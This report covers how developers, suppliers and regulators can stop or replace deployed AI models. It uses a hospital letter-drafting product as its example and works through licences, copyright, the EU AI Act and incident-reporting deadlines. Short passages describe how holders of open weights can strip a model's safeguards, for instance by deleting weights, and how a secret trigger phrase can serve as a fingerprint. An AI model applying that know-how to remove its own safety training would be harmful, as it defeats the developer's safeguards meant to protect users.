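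The arithmetic supports that advice. Suppose the new model leaves out an allergy in one letter in 1,000. A test on 200 letters has an 82% chance of missing the fault, and the firm would have to test about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A hospital that sends 4,000 letters a day would see about four of these omissions daily. Doctors who check every letter should catch some of them, but they may check less carefully if the old version rarely made that mistake.

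The hospital then has to approve the new version for clinical use, because its earlier approval was based on tests of a model that no longer exists. Whether a regulator must also approve the change depends on the product and the country. The firm may also have taken on further legal duties by fine-tuning the model.

Suppose the firm takes three weeks to choose a base model and sign a contract, one week to train and four weeks to test. It finishes on 9 December. If the hospital then needs 90 days for its approval, doctors can start using the new version on 9 March 2027, after 54 days without the product. With the six months' notice in OpenAI's policy, the new version would have been ready for use 36 days before the old one stopped working.

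### Who pays for the replacement

The firm would struggle to recover its costs from OpenAI. It could argue that OpenAI broke a promise by giving three months' notice instead of six. But the promise is on a documentation page and has an exception for safety and compliance. OpenAI's service terms require customers to use its APIs according to the documentation, but do not themselves commit OpenAI to the notice periods. Even if the claim succeeded, the main agreement would probably prevent the firm from recovering lost profits.

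The firm therefore pays for the new training and testing, and for running two models side by side while the hospital decides. If it sells the product at a fixed price, it also absorbs any increase in the cost of the model. According to TecAdmin, a firm that moves from GPT-5 mini to the recommended replacement pays $1.00 instead of $0.25 per million input tokens, and $5.00 instead of $2.00 per million output tokens.

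The hospital pays for its doctors' time in checking the new version unless its contract says otherwise. Under the model contract by Bridge and colleagues, the firm must tell the hospital promptly about a change of base model. The end of the contract triggers the export, the 90 days of help and the certificate of destruction, and a written request can also trigger the export. Retiring a base model does not by itself trigger any of them.

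If the hospital decides to leave, a copy of the adapter would be useless after 14 January, whenever it was exported, because neither the hospital nor its new supplier could run GPT-4.1 mini. The hospital would do better to ask for the training examples it has a right to use, the test letters and the record of errors its doctors found, since a new supplier could use all of these with a different model.

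## Can a developer stop a model whose weights it has released?

The software firm in the example chain could have avoided OpenAI's January deadline by fine-tuning an open-weight model and running it on its own machines. A developer cannot turn off weights that other people have downloaded and can only demand that they stop using them. Whether it can make them stop depends on the licence, whether a court would enforce it, and whether the developer can find the copies.

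Suppose the firm downloads one of Meta's Llama models, fine-tunes it on clinical letters and installs a copy on the hospital's servers. A year later, Meta discovers that the firm has broken the Llama licence. Meta can probably end the firm's rights, but the hospital has done nothing wrong and needs to know whether it can keep using its copy.

### What each licence lets a developer end

Meta may terminate the Llama 3.2 licence if the licensee breaches any term, and the licence sets no period for fixing the breach. According to ConductAtlas' *License Termination*, a summary of the earlier Llama 3 licence, the licensee must stop using the model and delete it after termination. The licensee would still own its changes to the model, but it could not run them without Meta's weights.

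Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (April 2025) also ends automatically if a licensee sues Meta or anyone else over intellectual property in the model or its output. Suppose the hospital held a Llama licence and sued the software firm, believing that the drafted letters copied a template the hospital owned. The hospital would lose its licence on the day it filed the claim, even if it later won.

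Responsible AI licences (RAIL) let people copy and change a model but ban certain uses. One of them, CreativeML Open RAIL-M, was written for the image generator Stable Diffusion. It bans using the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation" (quoted in Henderson and Lemley, 2024, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*). A similar ban in a language model's licence could cover using the model to write a letter that explains a blood test.

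Anyone who passes on a model under this RAIL licence must put the same bans in their own agreement with the recipient. The licence's copyright permission is irrevocable and there is no general termination clause, so to stop a banned use, a developer would have to argue that it falls outside the permission. The licence also reserves the developer's right to restrict violating uses remotely, but an ordinary file of weights contains no mechanism to do this.

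Some newer licences are aimed at cloud companies more than at harmful uses. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Its licence requires any company that runs a "Model as a Service" business to sign a separate agreement if the company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over 12 consecutive months. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* quotes the definition, which covers businesses that give others access to a language model, or to fine-tuning, with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. The definition excludes products in which the model only powers specific features, and services that only relay requests.

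The letter-drafting product probably falls within that exclusion. But the licence's test applies to the whole corporate group, so if a large cloud company bought the software firm, the firm could need Moonshot's agreement before using K3, or its own tuned version, for any commercial purpose. A separate clause requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently.

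Moonshot's previous licence, for Kimi K2, was looser. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, notes that it required large products to display the model's name but did not require cloud companies to make a deal with Moonshot. Xu and Webster, in *Kimi's Tightrope*, write that the new threshold covers almost every cloud platform that resells models, while companies using K3 internally should still pay nothing. A government can stop a contract between two companies more easily than a download, and Xu and Webster warn that commercial deals bring a new risk while the US government considers ways to restrict Chinese open-weight models.

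Meta has adopted a similar threshold. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that a corporate group with more than $20 million in annual revenue must notify Meta and sign a commercial licence before offering Muse Spark Open through an API. But in August 2026 Meta released a smaller model, the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer, under the much more permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

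### How far Apache 2.0 has spread

Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence, lets anyone use, change and redistribute the work for any purpose, provided they pass on the licence and certain notices. The copyright permission is irrevocable, so a developer that regrets releasing a model under Apache 2.0 can take down its own copy and release the next version on stricter terms, but it cannot withdraw the permission from people who have complied with the licence.

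In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, on 11 January 2026. They found that 307 had permissive licences, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT, a similar but shorter licence. Only 106 models came with an acceptable use policy.

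Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 96 of the 500. Most used Apache 2.0 and a few used MIT. Alibaba also publishes a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the licences nor the accompanying documentation mentions it. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 leaves no room for such restrictions, because it grants broad rights and sets out all the conditions for redistribution. If the software firm tuned a Qwen model under Apache 2.0, Alibaba would find it very hard to use the policy to stop the firm.

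In January, Google's Gemma models, which made up 17 of the 500, still came with a separate Google policy on prohibited uses. A firm therefore has to check the licence of the exact version it downloads, not just the model family. Meta's Llama licence allows termination for any breach, but Meta now also has a model that it cannot recall under the terms it chose.

### Does the hospital's right survive the firm's breach?

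The hospital's position depends partly on who licensed its copy. If the software firm shared its own permission, the hospital's right might end with the firm's. If the developer licensed the hospital directly, the hospital has a separate right that it can lose only through its own conduct.

The Llama licence suggests that Meta licenses each recipient directly. Its term begins when someone accepts the agreement or gains access to the materials, so the hospital can argue that it has its own agreement with Meta. But the licence does not expressly say that a recipient's rights survive if Meta terminates the firm's licence for breach.

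The timing of the breach could matter. If the firm delivered the model in March and broke the licence in June, the hospital received its copy from a firm that had the right to distribute it. If Meta terminated the firm's licence in June and the firm delivered another copy in July, Meta could argue that the July copy was never lawful. The hospital would want dated delivery records and a contract that made the firm responsible for any loss.

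Apache 2.0 is more favourable to the hospital. Each contributor to the work grants permission directly to each user, so the hospital does not depend on the firm for rights in the original model. The firm may set its own terms for its changes. The RAIL licence has the same structure, except that its bans on certain uses still apply when the model is passed on.

Kimi K3's licence draws heavily on the MIT licence, which grants permission to any person who obtains a copy. If K3's grant works the same way, the hospital would get its rights from Moonshot. The K3 licence's thresholds also apply to derivative works, so fine-tuning the model does not remove them.

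A tuned model can fall under two licences at once. Chae and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that trained smaller models to imitate its own larger one. DeepSeek released the smaller models under the MIT licence, but it built them from other companies' base models, so a firm that uses them must also comply with the licences of those base models.

Under version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), a 2007 licence for free software, each recipient automatically receives a licence from the original licensors. If a firm that distributes copies violates the GPL, it loses its own rights, but anyone who received a copy from it keeps theirs as long as they comply.

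The GPL also lets a violator regain its rights. Suppose the firm stops all violations on 1 March. Its rights return provisionally at once, and they become permanent if the copyright holder sends no notice within 60 days, by 30 April. If the copyright holder does send a notice, and it is the first the firm has received from that holder, the firm regains its rights permanently by fixing the violation within 30 days. For a notice received on 10 March, the deadline is 9 April.

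| Licence | How the developer's permission can end | Time to fix a breach | Source of the hospital's right to the original model | If the firm loses its licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Termination for any breach, or automatically after certain lawsuits | None | Probably Meta | Not stated |
| CreativeML Open RAIL-M | No general termination clause | None stated | The developer | Hospital probably keeps its right, with the same bans |
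| Kimi K3 | Large model-hosting businesses need a separate agreement | None in the threshold clause | Probably Moonshot | Hospital probably keeps its right, with the same thresholds |
| Apache 2.0 | Copyright permission is irrevocable, but patent rights end after certain patent lawsuits | None stated | Each contributor | Hospital keeps its right |
| GPL version 3 | Automatically on a violation | 30 days after a first notice, or reinstatement 60 days after stopping if no notice comes | The original licensors | Hospital expressly keeps its right |

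A licensee that breaches a licence with no cure period can be liable for copyright infringement. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 Milan court ruling on a permissive software licence. The court held that failing to comply removed the licence retroactively, which made a company's commercial distribution copyright infringement.

Developers who want to control how people use a model would still have little reason to choose the GPL. It forbids extra restrictions on recipients, so a developer could not combine it with a ban on medical uses. But a developer could borrow the GPL's rules on survival and reinstatement for a custom licence. Neither rule would stop the developer from acting against the party that broke the terms.

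### Why a court might not enforce the licence

All of this assumes that people need the developer's permission to use the weights, which Henderson and Lemley doubt. In US law, copyright protects works by human authors. In March 2023 the US Copyright Office compared prompting an AI system to instructing a commissioned artist, because the person describes what they want and the machine decides how to produce it. Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to training, since engineers choose the data and the method but an automated process sets the model's billions of weights.

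A second obstacle to copyright in the weights is that US copyright does not cover procedures or methods of operation. Henderson and Lemley regard weights as functional because the weights determine the calculations that turn an input into an output. They also consider whether a developer could claim copyright in its selection of training data. Most developers collect that data from the internet and filter it automatically, which leaves little human creativity to protect. The software that runs a model probably does have copyright protection, but users can replace it with other software that reads the same weights.

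The usual threat behind a software licence is that a company infringes copyright if it copies the software after losing the licence. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, the company can copy them without permission, so it loses nothing when the developer withdraws the licence.

The developer might sue for breach of contract instead. But contract law is state law in the US, and federal copyright law overrides, or preempts, state-law claims that recreate a copyright owner's rights. Preemption can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect, since otherwise a company could use a contract to restrict what Congress left free for anyone to use. Courts generally ask whether the claim has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

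US courts disagree about whether copyright law overrides contracts that restrict copying. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago held that a simple two-party contract is not equivalent to a copyright, because it binds only those who agreed to it. Many courts follow that decision. In 2022, however, an appeals court in New York rejected a claim by Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics, that Google had breached the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that its contract claim was about control over copying.

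A 2024 ruling in California took a broader approach. The social media company X had sued Bright Data for collecting and selling public posts from X's site. Judge William Alsup held that X's claims conflicted with the purpose of copyright law, because X was using standard terms to create a private copyright system over material it did not own.

Henderson and Lemley think that preemption threatens some licence terms more than others. Bans on building competing models are the most vulnerable, because they restrict what people do with material that the developer probably does not own. Bans on impersonation or unauthorised medical advice are more likely to survive, because they protect the public rather than the developer's control over copying. A ban on commercial use falls in between, because courts have often allowed claims based on a promise to pay.

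Even an enforceable contract binds only its parties. Users must click to accept the terms before downloading Llama or Stable Diffusion from the official source, which probably creates a contract between them and the developer. But people regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing. If a second software firm downloaded the first firm's tuned model from a page without the original terms, it might have no contract with the developer.

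If the developer does have a copyright in the weights, it is subject to the doctrine of copyright misuse, which stops owners from using a copyright to control things it does not cover. In *Lasercomb America v. Reynolds* (1990), a federal appeals court ruled against a software licence that barred customers from developing competing products for 99 years. A ban on training competing models could meet the same objection. If there is no copyright, the misuse doctrine may not apply, but competition law and public policy could still defeat the ban.

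Other laws offer developers little help. Trade secret law cannot easily protect weights that the developer has published. Henderson and Lemley do not think that removing safeguards from lawfully downloaded weights counts as breaking into a computer, since the developer gave the user the entire model.

### What a developer could reply

On authorship, a developer could point out that courts protect compiled programs, even though a machine produced the ones and zeros and no human can easily read them. Someone who downloads a model also copies the whole file, not just a functional part of it. Henderson and Lemley respond that compiled code translates something a programmer wrote, whereas no engineer wrote the weights in any form. This difference is real but weaker where engineers made many deliberate choices about a model's data and behaviour.

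Courts have not settled who, if anyone, owns a model's weights. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rule that a copyrighted work needs a human author. That case concerned a picture whose owner named an AI system as its sole author. A developer would name its engineers instead, so the ruling does not decide who owns weights. Chae and colleagues, writing in 2026, still found no settled precedent on weights. Henderson and Lemley also cite scholars who raise similar doubts about Canadian and EU law.

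The reply on contracts is stronger. In courts that follow *ProCD*, a developer has a reasonable claim against a company that clicked to accept the licence and then used the model in a banned way. Henderson and Lemley accept that some narrow terms on responsible use may be enforceable. The software firm in the example can therefore rely on their argument less than someone who found the weights on another website can.

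A licence may also work without a lawsuit. A hospital's lawyers are unlikely to approve a product whose developer has demanded its deletion, even if they think the developer would lose in court. Large cloud companies have a similar reason to sign Moonshot's agreement. Chae and colleagues suggest that sharing platforms could remove or restrict models repeatedly linked to misuse, which would not require a court ruling on who owns the weights.

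In March 2023, Meta began sending copyright takedown requests to websites that hosted unofficial copies of its first Llama model. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta eventually gave up as the copies spread and some recipients contested the requests. As of 2024, they knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms, despite clear evidence of misuse.

Developers may have a further reason not to sue. Many of them train on material from websites whose terms forbid automated collection. A developer that persuaded a court to enforce its own terms strictly could strengthen those websites' cases against it.

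A licence is therefore most effective against companies that are large, easy to identify and worried about their reputation. It is least effective against anonymous people who obtained the weights elsewhere, who include many of the people a developer would most want to stop. Public authorities can act without relying on the licence. In August 2024, for example, San Francisco's City Attorney sued operators of websites that used modified open models to create sexual images of people without their consent, under California's law on unfair business practices.

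Weak copyright has a mixed effect on the hospital. If nobody owns the weights, the hospital never needed a permission that the firm's breach could take away. But the GPL's protections also rest on copyright, and the hospital may still owe duties under its contract with the firm. It would be unwise to build a clinical service that depends on winning the argument that nobody owns the weights.

### How licence labels change along the chain

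A later recipient may also obey the wrong licence because its copy is mislabelled. Jewitt and colleagues call this "license laundering". Their July 2026 study measures how often it happens by tracing licence labels from a dataset to a model trained on it, and from that model to an application that uses it.

They took the links between datasets and models from information that publishers had entered on Hugging Face. They found applications by searching GitHub for code that calls those models, and identified each application's licence with a scanning tool. This produced 294,012 possible chains. They then removed models that no application called directly and chains with licence labels they could not classify. The remaining 232,270 chains covered 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications.

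The researchers sorted the labels into seven categories, from permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 to "unknown", which includes missing labels. They found that 62.3% of chains included at least one item with an unknown licence. In 91,067 chains, about 39%, an unknown licence upstream became a definite label downstream.

One example is the small language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which 1,656 applications use. It is labelled Apache 2.0, but of the 21 datasets its publisher lists, nine have no declared licence and three require anyone who adapts them to keep the same terms. A software firm that checked only the label would miss this, and the owner of one of those datasets could still bring a claim.

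Restrictions also disappeared in the 87,639 chains where every item had a known licence. Permissive licences survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while every category of licence that imposes significant obligations survived less than 7% of the time. Licences written for AI models, such as RAIL and Llama's, passed from model to application in 4.2% of cases. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has such a licence, but of the 321 applications that use it and have known licences, 314 dropped the label.

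That last result probably overstates the loss of legal duties. An application's label may describe only the code its programmers wrote, and a program that calls a model does not necessarily count as an adaptation of it. The programmers could comply with StarCoder's licence and still release their own code under MIT. Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge that they tracked labels and did not assess the legal position.

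The totals also depend heavily on a few popular datasets. The top 10% of datasets with unknown licences accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model gained a definite label. The image dataset ImageNet-1K was used in 243 models and, through them, in 1,709 applications. If its owners stated a clear licence, thousands of chains would change category, so the figures do not represent thousands of separate decisions to ignore a licence.

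Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data in a form the researchers could use, and the sample favours popular models. Publishers who disclose their data may be more careful than others, or they may reveal more of their mistakes. The researchers also counted labels such as "other" as unknown, although some may refer to a real custom licence.

For the example firm, the study's largest gap is that it does not measure what happens to licences between a base model and its fine-tuned versions. It shows that labels are unreliable on either side of that step, but not how many people who tuned Llama kept the Llama licence. It is therefore weak evidence about how many tuned models are no longer distributed under the original developers' terms.

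### Tracing a model's descent

If labels go missing, a developer can look for evidence in the model itself. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a tuned model still resembles its base. Models that different companies trained from scratch lack this resemblance, even if they share a design. A developer with access to both sets of weights can compare them to estimate whether one model descends from the other, which is a form of model fingerprinting.

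The method fails if the suspected copy is on a hospital's private server, where the developer may be able to test only the model's replies. To prepare for this, the developer can train the model before release to give a fixed answer to a secret phrase, such as an odd string of words that no doctor would type. If the letter-drafting product returns that answer, it probably contains the developer's model. But the test could miss a copy if the product forces every reply into letter format or the firm's fine-tuning has erased the response.

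A model trained on another model's output has its own weights, so comparing the two models' weights may not reveal the copying. Henderson and Lemley mention research on hidden markers that could detect it, but a marker would have to survive both the copying and any later training.

A fingerprint's usefulness depends on its error rates and on how many models the developer checks. Suppose a test finds 95% of descendants and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models. A developer checks 10,000 models, of which 200 descend from its own. The test finds 190 of the 200 but also flags 98 of the 9,800 unrelated models, so about a third of the flagged models would be unrelated.

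The developer could require a closer match before it accuses anyone, but it would then miss more real descendants. It would do better to treat the first result as a reason to investigate, and then ask the firm for its training records or run a second test that looks for different evidence. The second test would help less if the same feature of a model caused errors in both tests.

Even a correct match proves only where the model came from, not that the firm broke the licence or that the hospital lacks one. A perfect fingerprint for a model released under Apache 2.0 might identify thousands of lawful descendants and no unlawful ones.

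### Controlling access to the weights

A gated download requires people to identify themselves or accept terms before they receive the weights. This gives the developer a clearer contract with the first recipient, a list of names, and a chance to refuse people. If the software firm broke the terms, the developer would know whom to contact and could deny it the next version. But the gate has no effect on a copy that the firm passes on. Stable Diffusion's official download requires users to accept its terms, yet Henderson and Lemley found a third-party site that offered access with no terms on the page.

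Developers can also train a model to refuse forbidden requests, but people who have the weights can undo that training. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which deleting 3% of a model's weights removed its safeguards. Other researchers are developing weights that resist harmful retraining. These weights make misuse harder, but an attacker with full access and enough resources can still succeed.

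A hardware lock would give the developer more control. The developer would deliver the weights encrypted, and a protected chip would decrypt them only after proving that it was running approved software. The developer could issue keys that expired after 30 days. To stop the firm's model, it would not renew the key, and the model would stop running when the current key expired.

Locking weights to protected hardware works only if they never leave it unencrypted. One successful attack could produce an unencrypted copy that runs on ordinary hardware, and the developer could not recall it. A developer also cannot add a lock to weights it has already published. It could lock the next version, but people could keep using and fine-tuning the old one.

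A locked model would also no longer be open-weight in the usual sense, because the user would depend on the developer's continued approval. The hospital might choose local weights so that it can keep writing letters when an outside service fails, but a key server failure could still stop the product. Before buying, the hospital should ask how long the model runs after a failed renewal. If the key lasts 24 hours, the hospital could have one day to find another way to write its letters.

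## When does the law require, permit or limit a stop?

A company that has grounds under its contract or licence to stop a model can usually choose whether to do so. The European Union's AI Act will remove that choice for some products by requiring both the hospital and the software firm to act when a product looks unsafe. Most of these duties do not apply yet. Other laws affect stops less directly, by setting deadlines for accident reports or making a company pay for harm that an update could have prevented.

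### What applies now

The AI Act treats a finished AI system separately from the general-purpose model inside it. Under the Act, a "provider" is whoever develops a system or model and supplies it under their own name. In the example chain, the software firm is the provider of the letter-drafting system, the developer is the provider of the model, and the hospital is a deployer.

The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system is generally high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency. It is also high-risk if it is a regulated product that needs an outside body's approval, as many medical devices do, or if it helps keep such a product safe. A product that only turns consultation notes into letters may fall outside both groups, but one that recommended changes to a patient's medication could well be a medical device.

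In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties because technical standards and national approval bodies were running late, as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the duties will apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Act therefore does not yet require a hospital to suspend a high-risk product as of December 2026.

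The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models on the market before 2 August 2025, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

### How a stop would spread under the Act

Suppose in September 2028 the letter-drafting product is a high-risk medical device, and a doctor finds that two letters left out an allergy even though everyone followed the instructions. Article 26, as worded in May 2026, requires the hospital to suspend use if it has reason to think the product, used as instructed, may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The hospital must also tell the national authority and either the software firm or whoever sold it the product, without undue delay.

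The firm then has its own duty. According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider that has reason to think its system does not comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". Withdrawal stops further supply, while disabling or recall also affects customers who already have the product. The firm must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers, so the other 39 hospitals should hear about the fault.

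Both articles use the phrase "reason to consider", a low standard of evidence much like the "reasonable belief" that lets Anthropic suspend a customer. Anthropic can choose whether to act, but the hospital must act and gets no cure period. The firm has more options, since it might be able to correct the fault by blocking letters for patients with recorded allergies and leaving the rest of the product running.

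But the hospital's duty to suspend use is triggered by a risk, whereas the firm's duty to correct or withdraw its product is triggered by non-compliance. If the firm believes that its product complies, it must still investigate the risk with the hospital and inform the authority. In the meantime, it could keep supplying the same model to the other 39 hospitals while the first hospital wrote its letters by hand.

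The hospital's duty to suspend also depends on whether its staff followed the instructions. If the instructions require a doctor to check every letter and nobody does, the hospital is breaking its duty to use the product as instructed. The hospital is less clearly required to suspend the product, since the remedy is to start checking the letters. Article 26 does not specify when a hospital may resume using a suspended product.

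The duty to inform mostly covers companies further down the supply chain, and Article 20 does not mention the developer or the cloud platform. The Act uses "distributor" to mean a company that sells the finished system, not a cloud platform that supplies the model. If the omissions came from the base model, other firms that had built products on it might not hear about them unless the software firm's contract required it to tell the developer.

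### What suppliers owe the software firm

Article 25 partly fills this gap. The provider of a high-risk system and each company that supplies a model, tool or service for it must sign a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The July 2026 amendments added "AI model" to the list of supplies, which makes clear that the model's developer is covered. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) warns that real chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act.

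Article 25 does not mention notice before a model is withdrawn. The software firm could argue that it needs notice to comply, because it has to test any replacement before hospitals use it. The developer could reply that it owes the firm help with compliance but not continued supply, and that a firm without a working model can comply by shutting down its product. The developer's reading seems stronger, so the firm should negotiate a contractual notice period.

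The Act exempts free and open-source components from the written agreement requirement, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. The text therefore appears to require a firm that downloads an open-weight Qwen model for a high-risk product to have an agreement with Alibaba. A developer probably could not negotiate with every firm that downloads its model, though a standard document might be enough. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

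A hospital can also become a provider without training anything, for example by using the letter-drafting product to decide which emergency patients to treat first. If the product was not high-risk before, this new purpose makes it high-risk, and the hospital takes on the provider's duties, including the duty to correct or withdraw the system. The software firm is no longer the provider of that system, but it must give the hospital documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing.

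The firm can avoid that duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A ban in the hospital's contract could therefore give the firm a reason to stop the hospital and free the firm from having to help the hospital comply with the Act.

### When the Commission can stop a model

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where necessary and appropriate. It can also ask for specific safety measures if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, which broadly means a large-scale risk from the most capable models. The AI Office may hold talks with the developer first. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

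The European Commission can fine a developer that does not comply with such a request. Its page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* gives the maximum fine as 3% of global annual turnover, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe €600 million. The same page describes technical talks as the AI Office's first choice.

The European Commission gained a faster power in July 2026. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, the Commission must have evidence that at first sight shows a breach of the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

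Before the Commission fines a developer, it must give the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. The provision on interim measures sets no such period. A software firm whose complaint started the proceedings may comment before the Commission closes them, but the regulation gives no similar right to firms that depend on the model and want it to stay available. Those firms would probably learn of an urgent order when the developer carried it out.

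In the example chain, the Commission supervises the developer's model and a national authority supervises the software firm's product. Either regulator could cause a stop. Under Article 75, if the national authority cannot get information about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant, a long wait if the hospital has already suspended the product.

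When one company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office has sole responsibility for the system, except in areas such as medical devices and other regulated products. The office must notify the national authority before it restricts or withdraws such a system. Article 75a, added in July 2026, lets the office order access to the system, require a company to keep its records, and inspect the company's premises.

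### When a fine-tuner becomes the provider of a model

The software firm is already the provider of its letter-drafting system. If it changes the model enough, it also becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model. It would then have the duties of a model provider, and the Commission could ask it to withdraw its modified model.

The Act does not define how much a firm must change a model to become the provider of the modified version. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) propose that a firm generally becomes the provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. The Commission tied the threshold to the original model's training because changing a large model takes more computing than making a similar change to a small one.

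Training computing is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the weights) by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. Suppose the original model has 8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The software firm trains on 5,000 letters of about 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, which makes 15 million tokens:

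6 × 8 billion × 15 million = 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The firm has used one-millionth of the computing used to train the original model, and would need over 300,000 times what it has used to reach the threshold. It would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, or 5 billion letters. A hospital that writes 4,000 letters a day would need about 3,400 years to produce them.

A firm that doesn't know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it uses a fixed threshold: a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. In the example, the fixed threshold is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a seventh of the threshold based on actual training compute. A developer that keeps its training figures secret can therefore lower the threshold at which a fine-tuner becomes a provider, though an ordinary clinical fine-tune would still use far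 less compute than that.

If a firm did cross it, its documentation would have to cover only its own changes and data. If the original model had systemic risk, the firm would also have to notify the Commission and assess the risks of the new version.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They also leave open who counts as the modifier when a firm tunes a model on someone else's servers. One of their footnotes suggests control over the weights may be an important factor. If so, the developer might count as the modifier of a model it tuned for the software firm, even though the firm chose the data.

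The amount of computing used is also a poor measure of danger. Training on 5,000 examples could teach a model to leave out warnings about drug interactions, and it would count as the same amount of computing as training on 5,000 good letters. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining a computing threshold with a structured review of what the change might do, including whether it adds or increases a risk.

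*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, concludes that the original developer implicitly remains responsible for changes below the threshold, even though the Act does not require the fine-tuner to tell the developer what it did. An exception may apply if the fine-tuner releases the model under its own name. Orrick also notes that the guidelines do not make clear whether several small changes count together toward the threshold.

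Orrick advises developers to solve the problem by contract. Developers could require fine-tuners to report changes, accept audits, pay for any fines they cause, and avoid certain kinds of modification. A rule meant to spare small firms from regulation could therefore give developers a reason to demand more control over those firms.

Developers of open models have less freedom to do this, because the Act excuses them from some duties only if their licence is free and open-source. The guidelines allow such a licence to include narrow restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on dangerous medical uses might be allowed, but a ban on building competing models almost certainly would not.

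### Deadlines for reporting serious incidents

A serious incident report can lead to a stop because it brings in an authority that can order one. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident as soon as it finds that the system caused or probably caused it. The provider has at most 15 days to report, counted from when it learns of the incident or, "where applicable", from when the deployer does. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, such as the power supply. The national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

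This article has formally applied since 2 August 2026 because the EU did not postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* does not list incident reporting among the areas where enforcement began in August. The reporting duty probably has little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply.

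The European Commission also missed the Act's 2 August 2025 deadline for guidance on these reports. Its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) is dated 26 September.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers of the largest models, not to hospitals or firms that adapt them. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone faces imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives frontier developers 72 hours to report. Both laws cover catastrophic risks, so a letter that left out an allergy would not normally trigger either.

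| Rule | Who reports | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | 15 days |
| EU AI Act | Provider of a high-risk system | Death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act | Provider of a high-risk system | Widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU AI Act | Developer of a model with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" |
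| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developer | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| Cohere's terms on Bedrock | Customer | Breach by one of its users | "Immediately" |
| Model contract by Bridge and colleagues | Supplier | Material change to an upstream licence | "Promptly" |

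The last two rows are contract terms about breaches and licences, not accidents, but they show how loosely contracts can set deadlines for passing on information. Suppose an ambulance service uses a high-risk system to decide which emergency calls to answer first. A patient dies, and on 1 March the service learns that the system may have been the cause. Its contract requires it to tell the software firm "promptly", and the service takes five days to do so.

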